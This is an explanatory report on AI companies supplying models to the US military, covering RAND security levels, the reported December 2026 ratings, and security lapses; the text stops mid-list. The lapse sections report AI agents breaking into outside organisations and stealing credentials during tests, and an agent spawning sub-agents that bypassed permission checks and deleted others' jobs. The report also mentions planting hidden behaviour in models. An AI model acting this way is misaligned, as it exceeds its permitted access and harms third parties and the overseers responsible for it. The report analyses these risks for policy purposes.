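# Should an AI company expand its military contracts when it cannot fully protect sensitive information?

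## What AI companies supply to the military, and what is in dispute

Several American companies that build general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sell them to defence departments. The biggest publicly known customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. Its staff use the models for paperwork, logistics, intelligence analysis and some combat planning, on both ordinary office networks and classified ones.

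On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessors had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a company at that level can withstand conventional cyberattacks but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the ratings come from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify them. The ratings cover only these two companies, so they are not evidence that Google or xAI does better.

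Should an AI company agree to supply a defence department with more models, on more sensitive networks and adapted to military work, if it has reason to think a capable state's hackers could get into its systems? Companies do receive requests like this. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department later told the outlet that published the report that the papers it relied on were drafts and that the final contract had no such term.

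### Models, weights and safeguards

A model of this kind is a program that has learned, from enormous amounts of data, to recognise patterns in language and produce a fitting response. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice a theft. People call a model an agent when it works through many steps using tools, such as the ability to run code or send messages.

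Safeguards are everything that limits what a model will do. Some are trained into the model's weights, teaching it to decline certain requests; each such response is called a refusal. Others operate outside the weights, including input and output filters, monitoring software and account controls. If a copy of the model leaves the company, it keeps its trained refusals, but filters and monitoring work only if someone keeps running them. A usage policy, the company's written rules for customers, is a contract term and does not technically restrict the model.

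*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, gives the best public description of how this works for a military customer. The commercial version of Claude has trained refusals, a usage policy, and software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has monitoring software that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy is also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

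Agencies want such versions because the ordinary ones can refuse work the agencies need done. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Standard Claude may also refuse to work with classified material, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), so the company trained Claude Gov to handle it. An agency can therefore have good reason to ask for a safeguard-relaxed model, meaning one altered or run with some filters off so that it refuses less for an approved customer, but losing such a model would be more worrying than losing a standard one.

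### Four ways a model reaches the military

How much a supplier's weakness matters depends a lot on where the model runs. There are roughly four arrangements, and they overlap in practice.

| Arrangement | Who runs the computers | Who can see the data | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud service | The AI company or a commercial cloud firm | The customer, and the company as far as its monitoring reaches | The company |
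| Government cloud | A cloud firm, in an environment authorised for government data | The department, and the firm's administrators unless controls stop them | The company, by supplying a new version |
| Copy on a classified network | A cloud firm or defence contractor with clearance | The department, and the supplier only if the contract gives it a monitoring role | Depends on the contract: Anthropic cannot alter an installed Claude Gov, while OpenAI can update its own filters |
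| Another contractor's product | The contractor or its cloud firm | The department and, depending on the set-up, the contractor | The contractor chooses which model to build in |

Anyone can sign up for the public service, which is the most convenient option but gives the company the most control and the military the least. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official did not say that government work was going through the private account, but a gap that wide gives staff a constant reason to use one for it.

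A government cloud offers much the same service in an environment that the government has checked. The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. "Level 7", which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as semi-official, covers the most restricted networks. The grade applies to the place where the data sits and the service that handles it, so a Level 5 authorisation does not show that the laboratory where the developer trained the model is secure against spies.

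Contracts to supply AI on classified networks, which the government keeps apart from the internet, differ more than the shared label suggests. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role ends with handing over the model. Once the Pentagon has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The installed copy changes only when a newly trained model replaces it, and the cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement before approving it. Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the court accepting it, but the government did not rebut it.

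OpenAI describes nearly the opposite arrangement for its own classified work. Under the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safeguards around it, including classifiers (small programs that flag forbidden uses) that it can update. Cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI says this protects against misuse better than a usage policy alone, and that seems right. But a supplier that can enforce limits has access to the system, and an attacker who takes over the supplier's staff accounts or update process might gain that access. Outsiders can't judge how well the contract guards against that. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the government blacked out the whole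 "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract.

AI companies can also supply the military with open models. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models, so the Pentagon or a contractor can inspect and modify them, according to TechSpot. Nobody needs to steal a model that is free to download, but a version the military had adapted with its own data would still need protection.

In the last arrangement, another company stands between the developer and the soldier. Claude reached classified users largely through Maven, a military data and targeting platform from the contractor Palantir. The model inside Maven can change while users keep the same platform. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told Vincent that by September 2026 Palantir's Maven work had moved off Anthropic, and Maven's users were working with ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Other defence contractors have sold the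 government products that include Claude or that they built with its help. A flaw in one model can therefore appear in systems whose buyers never dealt with the model's developer.

### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a contract each, worth up to $200 million, though that ceiling does not show what the department actually spent. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the firms were to develop AI agents for national security missions, which the department did not name. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained are a bit more specific. They call for prototypes for uses ranging from warfighting and intelligence to logistics, and they set up a two-way exchange of information. An amendment of February 27, 2026 lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands,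 the headquarters that run military operations. This arrangement is closer to joint development than to buying a software licence.

Anthropic dropped out of the group in early 2026. It refused to lift its usage policy's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts.

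The next large step came on May 1, 2026, with agreements to put AI on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are an odd mix, since Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computers that models run on as well as models, and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model.

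The announcement also made the change look larger than it was. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already under contract and others were still settling details. According to SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI*, OpenAI confirmed that its part was the deal it had already announced, and it was unclear whether Amazon and Microsoft, which had long worked on classified systems, had agreed to anything very new.

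Most military users never use those networks. They use GenAI.mil, the platform for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It launched with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok on August 31, 2026, with all three at Level 5.

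The Department of War counted over 1.3 million people who had used the platform in its first five months. In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That was probably loose wording, because the Department of War said that month that 1.6 million people had ever used the platform. By late September, more than two million people were using it in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), so routine use is now heavy, whatever its level in June.

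Much of the military's use of AI is routine, which matters when weighing the risks. ChatGPT Mil is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and an Army chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told SecurityWeek that AI can also predict when a helicopter needs maintenance, or help tell civilian vehicles from military ones in drone video.

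Other uses are much closer to the fighting. Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The Intercept recounts a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude during the 2026 bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A corrupted target list is a more serious problem than a leaked travel form, so an argument that treats all "military AI" alike will overstate some risks or understate others.

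By December 2026, the Pentagon had three companies' models on GenAI.mil and agreements with eight suppliers for classified networks. Anthropic was still excluded. A federal appeals court upheld a Pentagon designation of the company on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The company kept selling to the rest of the government, with a new agreement on October 27 covering federal, state and local bodies.

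Much less detail is public about what AI companies supply to allied governments. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. These partnerships are narrower than deploying a model on a secret military network.

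### Company security and deployment security

People arguing about these contracts often confuse two kinds of security. Company security covers the developer's offices, staff accounts, code, training computers and test systems. Deployment security covers the copy that the military runs: the network around it, the people with access to it and its logs. The RAND ratings are about company security, while most assurances that companies give about classified work are about deployment security.

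A March 2026 Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour in the middle of an operation. A court found that the company had no means of doing so once the model was installed, and I think that settles the point for Claude Gov. The finding does not settle what the company might do before installation, because Anthropic told the appeals court that it can influence its models "only prior to operational deployment".

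If an intruder broke into an AI company's training computers and planted hidden behaviour in its next model, the Pentagon could later install that model on a network no outsider can reach. The network would keep the intruder out, but the model would still contain the hidden behaviour.

AI companies' own safeguards do fail. Anthropic had meant to cut Claude off from the internet during 141,006 cybersecurity tests, but an error left a connection open in a handful of them. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reported that Claude broke into outside organisations and took credentials and a database from one. The breaches went back as far as April, and Anthropic found them only when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape. No foreign state or military copy of Claude was involved, so this is weak evidence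 about espionage, but it is better evidence that a company can wrongly believe for months that its systems are isolated. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, pointed out that Anthropic found the breaches because it looked for them, and that a developer that never looked would have had nothing to report.

A weakness at the supplier can harm the military in five ways:

- **Leaked information.** Military secrets can escape through the company's staff and systems, or through the model's own outputs.
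- **Tampering before delivery.** An attacker can alter the model, or the data it learns from, while it is still in the company's hands.
- **Stolen models.** A thief with the weights can run the model, and can study it for weaknesses that the military's copy shares.
- **Weaker safeguards.** A model that refuses less will also refuse less for an insider, an impostor or a thief.
- **Dependence on one supplier.** A breach or a quarrel can take away a model that military work has come to rely on.

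A sealed network helps a good deal against leaks but hardly at all against tampering, and it does nothing to prevent theft from the company's own servers. Dependence on a single model is a problem even when nobody attacks. The Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", Michael told Vincent, and a contract dispute exposed this.

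## How well AI companies protect their own systems

The ratings reported in December 2026 use a scale from RAND (2024), a study of how AI companies could prevent theft of their model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins. It then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker and defined five security levels, one for each class.

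| Level | Attackers a company at this level can probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins, access controls, regular updates, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of every sensitive access, outside security reviews, checks on suppliers |
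| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, joint approval for sensitive steps, elite outside testers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the few most capable states | A completely disconnected network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

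Each level includes everything below it. RAND also recommends more independent layers of defence at higher levels (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), so that an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the others.

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a military supplier. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack methods to be out of reach for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. A company can therefore meet every SL3 requirement and still leave several routes open to a state. State groups also stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about, so a company at SL4 cannot rely on software alone to enforce its rules.

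One of the SL4 measures is a hardware cap on how quickly data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The largest models take up terabytes. With a cap of one megabyte a second, copying a single terabyte would take more than eleven days, which gives the company a chance to notice the theft.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. So a company that falls short of SL5 is in the same position as every other company, and probably many government bodies. RAND's examples of well-defended organisations that suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies.

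RAND designed the scale to rate protection against the theft of model weights. It left out attacks that corrupt training data and most kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. RAND also didn't design the scale to measure how well a company protects its customers' information. A company that can't keep state hackers away from its most valuable files will probably struggle to keep them out of its email too, but that is an inference from the rating, and no reviewer has reported measuring it.

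RAND also called the levels a rough tool and warned that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and sometimes controversial. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the details of SL3 and the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation.

### The December 2026 ratings

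The most specific assessment of OpenAI's and Anthropic's security from a named source comes from Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices. According to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what a company needs to defend against a state like China.

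Anne Neuberger, who used to run intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and has also served as a deputy national security adviser, thought both companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Neither company seems to have disputed the rating. Anthropic replied that stopping advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter on which industry and government have to work together. Protothema reported that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Companies give this sort of answer when they don't want to discuss details, so the replies neither confirm the rating nor count against it.

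The evidence for the number is thin. Nobody has published the reviews, and Gupta, Protothema and Daily Sabah do not say who the reviewers were, when they did the work or which systems they examined. One number also cannot show how protection varies within a company, which might guard its stored model weights very well and its contractors' accounts badly. RAND similarly points out that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

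The main conclusion about Anthropic hardly depends on the newspaper's two unnamed sources, because the company had already conceded it in August. The case against OpenAI is weaker, since it consists mostly of the rating and Rosen's judgement. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security for AI data centres, gave some support to both in the undated talk *Security*, guessing that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart named no company and was giving one expert's impression, but it suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly typical.

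### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic has published the most on this subject. Its 186-page risk report of August 14, 2026 includes an appendix on the security of its model weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Their scope excludes both sophisticated insiders and state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of stopping those two groups.

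Anthropic's admission of weaknesses in its own systems is good evidence, because it had no reason to make itself look weaker than it is. Its claim about other companies deserves less weight, because it can only guess at what its rivals do and benefits if customers believe no competitor is better.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3", which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee, while ASL-3 doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet its own ASL-3 standard and still fall a little short of SL3, which would fit what Rosen said.

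The August report lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave the network, two-person approval for access to model weights, hardware security keys, and lists of the only programs allowed to run. Several go beyond basic good practice. RAND, for instance, places strict lists of permitted programs at SL4. But Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so readers can't tell which controls have known gaps. Publishing the gaps would help attackers, which is a fair reason for the redactions, but a military customer would need to see the full version.

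Anthropic expects its systems to become harder to protect. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which creates more places to attack. It also thinks models are improving faster than defences. And as it closes the easier ways to copy a model's abilities, such as training a rival model on the original's answers, stealing the model's weights becomes more attractive.

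The August report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released by then and that the company has no plans to release. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that its theft would be extremely bad, and objected that Anthropic still treats state attackers as beyond the scope of its protections. The objection is reasonable, because keeping a model off the market keeps customers from misusing it but does not stop a spy already inside the company's network from stealing it.

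By its own account, Anthropic supplies models while its security is below the level it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3 of its scaling policy, which sets safety measures for increasingly capable models, recommends that the industry meet RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) and protect against insiders, including the chief executive, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

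OpenAI has disclosed less, and most of the detail comes from reporting. Babel's *FT* (2025), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article based on sources inside the company, reports that OpenAI tightened security faster after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI began limiting sensitive projects to approved groups of staff. Employees working on the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, had to check that a colleague belonged to the same group before discussing it in a shared office. The company also moved much of its technology onto computers cut off from the internet, put fingerprint locks on some rooms, and blocked unapproved outside connections.

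On paper, some of these measures belong at SL4, so the December rating looks harsh. The sources may have described the best-protected parts of the company, or the measures may have protected secret research better than the weights of models that millions of people use every day. The reviewers may also have been strict. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the reviews.

The December ratings do not cover xAI, Google or Microsoft. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, according to thezvi. He was talking about safety rather than protection against theft, so his remark is a poor guide to how well xAI guards its weights. The Next Web observed in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own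 failures. This matters for the next part, where most of the examples are Anthropic's.

### The lapses of 2026

The best-known lapse of the year involved Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had released only to a limited set of users. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg story, reported on April 23 that a group of outsiders had been using the model since its release that month. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and it still had access when the story appeared.

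According to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The company had no evidence that the problem had spread further, and the supplier's name was not made public.

The August risk report describes an incident that sounds very similar. In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose staff rate and annotate model outputs, had used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same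 day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or get into the company's core networks.

Bloomberg and Anthropic very probably described the same event. The month, the model, the contractor and the supplier's systems all match, and two weeks is about right for a group that got in "earlier this month" and was still there in late April. The methods sound different, but using a hidden model requires both its address and a key, so one account may describe how the group got the address and the other how it got the key. The claim that the group "still has access" also fits if Anthropic first learned of the problem because of Bloomberg's reporting. However, neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the two accounts, and if they describe separate events, Anthropic lost control of the same restricted model twice in a month.

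The contractors could use the model but did not have a copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access quickly. The incident still counts against the company on RAND's scale, because RAND lists suppliers with access among the routes to stolen weights, and a company at SL3 should make sure its suppliers' security is as good as its own. A few curious contractors gained more access than they should have, and an intelligence service that placed someone at the same firm would presumably have been more careful to avoid getting caught.

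It might not have been hard to place someone there. Another lapse in the August report lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to models and judge the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages, so nobody reviewing the flags could have noticed that anything was missing.

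Anthropic later used another of its models to scan the stored conversations, and that model flagged 1,197 of them. Most came from the company's own teams or from people deliberately testing the limits. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. The check was sensible, but it relied on a model to pick out the right conversations from an enormous amount of text.

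Anthropic left the vetting of these 50,000 people to outside firms, many of which could not have screened out even the less capable weapons-seekers it worries about. The company wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of these firms. It concluded that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic's first risk report, from February, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised one of the report's ratings.

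The third case in the August report happened inside Anthropic. The company was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic discovered the problem because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record. It has since added controls that would probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of those computers.

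In 2026 Anthropic also left roughly 3,000 files publicly accessible, and about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, leaked. Source code for a tool is much less sensitive than the weights of the model behind it, and nobody can run Claude with the leaked code, but it could still be useful to a rival or a spy. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the know-how behind AI systems is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND proposed a separate five-level scale for it, and the December ratings, which use the older scale, do not cover this kind of loss.

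These cases suggest that Anthropic would not quickly notice an intruder. It learned of the Mythos access from an outsider and of the runaway agents from the damage they did. It learned of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces those break-ins to a wrong setting in an outside firm's test environment, so they too came about through a supplier.

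All of these intruders were clumsy or weren't trying to hide. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running campaigns by advanced hackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. If a state had copied a company's weights in 2025, the company might well not know yet.

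Still, three of the worst items on this list are public only because Anthropic chose to describe them, so the list does not show that Anthropic ranks last. Thezvi, who is critical of much of the August report, thought modestly better of the company for disclosing so much, assuming it had not left out something worse. That assumption is hard to test. Anthropic asked one of its own models to review the report before publication, and the model objected that the company had fully redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative.

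Other companies have had failures that were as bad or worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. RAND notes one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported losing model weights this way.

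Google and Microsoft have much longer experience of defending themselves against state hackers, partly because some of those attacks succeeded. In the campaign known as Operation Aurora, attackers tricked staff with fake messages and stole trade secrets from Google and other American companies. A 2010 report that RAND cites said the attackers had been able to alter Google's source code. In 2022 Microsoft confirmed that the Lapsus$ group had stolen some of its source code. Both companies have had years to learn from these incidents, but the incidents show that a large security budget doesn't guarantee protection, and that a buyer should ask Google and Microsoft for the same evidence as anyone else.

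### Why companies stop short of the top levels

Even if the companies know what SL4 involves, they don't implement it, partly because of the expense but more because of the time they would lose. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and whom RAND thanks for helping with its 2024 study, has argued that isolating systems and limiting access slow down research. RAND and Rosen say much the same.

Researchers improve a model by repeatedly changing it, testing it and examining its internals, and many people need access to the weights to do that. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Once the weights are on a disconnected network, staff need an approved way to bring in every new tool and take out every result. At SL5, a company would have to forbid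 engineers from plugging in an outside device even to repair a serious fault in a live service.

A second difficulty is that the companies sell access to their models over the internet, so the computers that serve customers can't be cut off from outside connections. A copy of a model on a classified military network may therefore be better protected than the copies its developer uses for research and for ordinary customers, and a thief who wants the weights would go after the copy that is easiest to reach.

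Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with dates, included a research project on extreme security measures, such as networks cut off from the outside. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase from mid-May to the end of September and moved the staff to more ordinary improvements across the company. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

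The decision to fix the ordinary gaps first is easy to defend, because RAND generally recommends finishing one security level before spending heavily on the next. The lapses of 2026 also involved things like a supplier's platform and a forgotten setting, and storing the model weights on disconnected systems would not have prevented them. But RAND also advises a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, alongside the basics. Anthropic thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its models could do the work of large teams of top researchers, which would make them far more valuable to a thief. Its target for the company-wide improvements is July 2027.

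Anthropic reported that by October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and was running real work in it to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had begun to put some of the controls into its live systems, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments in the near future. It had done little about the matching physical security. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity, although that figure would be the best evidence of whether the objection to isolation is strong.

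Strong security may slow research less than the companies feared. RAND suggested that well-designed software could let researchers work with model weights without being able to copy them, so that fewer people need full access. Its experts strongly favoured confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for this use. More recently, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of requirements meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states while taking as little of researchers' time as possible. Nobody has yet shown a design like these working at the scale of a large AI company.

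If Chinese hackers can copy an AI company's finished model, the company loses much of the lead over China that it gained by skipping security. This weakens the argument that slowing down would hand the lead to China. How much it does so depends on how likely a theft is, and the companies' own statements about that are not reassuring.

No single company has a good reason to isolate its systems on its own. Doing so would slow its progress while its rivals carried on, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company, who would suffer if a hostile state ran the model without safeguards. There is a fairly standard case for regulation when the people who bear a risk don't decide how much to spend on reducing it, and Neuberger's view that governments should require more security follows from that case. A rule covering every leading developer would also remove the fear of falling behind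 domestic competitors, though not foreign ones.

Rosen put more emphasis on government help, including access to specialist expertise and classified threat assessments. That also seems necessary, because companies can't defend against methods they have never heard of, and RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

A badly designed requirement could still do harm. RAND warned that very prescriptive rules can lead an organisation to focus on a checklist instead of its own weak points, and it did not intend its security levels to serve as a compliance regime. Experts also disagree most about the most expensive measures. Nobody knows how to build SL5, so companies could reasonably object to a law that required it immediately. They would find it much harder to object to a requirement to reach SL3 now, with an independent check, and SL4 by a fixed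 date. Anthropic already recommends SL4 for the whole industry.

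## How military secrets can leak through a company or its model

How much a break-in at an AI company would hurt the military depends on what military information the company has. Based on the December ratings, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can count on keeping a capable state out, so it seems sensible to assume that such a state will eventually read whatever is stored on their ordinary systems.

### What the Pentagon shares with the companies

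The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all contain an information-sharing clause. According to The Intercept, the clause lets the companies receive test data built around military uses, briefings on the department's missions and the threats it faces, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on those plans and brief the Pentagon on how their models perform. Google also agreed to describe how adversaries use AI, in unclassified and classified settings.

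The clause covers what the companies may receive, so it does not prove that the Pentagon sent all of it. The test data could be as revealing as the briefings, which sound like the most sensitive item. A test set pairs questions with the answers the military considers correct. If one test set checked whether a model can tell real missile launchers from decoys in satellite pictures, anyone who copied the questions and the model's scores would learn which decoys fool the model.

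Information can also leak through people. OpenAI may place engineers with combatant commands and with "service components, and theatre components", which are the parts of the armed forces that work under those commands or in a particular region. OpenAI describes the engineers as cleared, meaning the government has vetted them for access to secrets.

A security clearance is a judgement about a person and doesn't make that person's company email account secure. An engineer working at a military command will want to ask colleagues back at the company why the model keeps failing at some task, and the question may reveal the task. Calendars could also help a spy, because if six engineers fly to the same headquarters in one week, something is probably happening there.

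The table sets out what a break-in at a company's ordinary systems (email, shared files, staff accounts and the public chatbot service) could expose.

| Information | Within an intruder's reach? |
|---|---|
| Unclassified test data, briefing notes and adoption plans | Yes, if staff keep them on company systems |
| Messages and travel of engineers who work with commands | Probably, as far as they use company accounts |
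| Government work that staff paste into a personal chatbot account | Yes, for as long as the company stores the conversation |
| Classified briefings | Only if someone copies the content onto an ordinary system |
| What users type into Claude Gov on a classified network | No, because Anthropic never receives it |
| What users type into OpenAI's classified service | Unclear |

Anthropic cannot see what users type into an installed copy of Claude Gov, so even a hacker who controlled every computer at the company would not find those conversations there.

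OpenAI's case is harder to judge because the company is more involved. It says it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects the contract's limits, which requires someone to see some information about how people use the model, even if only the requests that its filters flag. Those records may never leave the classified network. The contract's "System Oversight" section might settle this, but the government blacked it out completely. OpenAI has at least limited what is at stake, since the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its services.

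Citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, the government also redacted the descriptions of new products and services that it added to the contracts as the work grew. In OpenAI's February 27 contract, Biddle found a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" with all the text beneath it blacked out. Refining a model for military work could mean adjusting its instructions or training it further on the military's own documents, which have very different implications for secrecy.

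The papers released for Google and xAI have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts when it published, so the omission doesn't show that those companies are less careful or see less.

### Reading a document and learning from it

When an analyst asks a model to summarise a report, the software gives the model the report's text along with the question. The model uses the text to produce an answer, but its weights do not change, so nothing of the report remains in the model once the software deletes the conversation. Copies may survive in logs or temporary storage, but administrators can find and erase them like any other file.

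Training a model on a secret military report changes the model's weights, which may retain some of the report's content even after the agency destroys every copy. That content would be spread over billions of numbers, so no one could pick out a passage and delete it. Anyone who uses the model might then be able to see parts of the report.

Memorisation happens through the ordinary steps of training:

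1. The training software shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)
2. The software compares this guess with the real next word and adjusts the weights slightly so that the real word becomes more likely.
3. Over a huge amount of text, most of these adjustments add up to general knowledge of grammar, facts and style. If the same passage comes round often enough, though, the model becomes nearly certain of each word in it.

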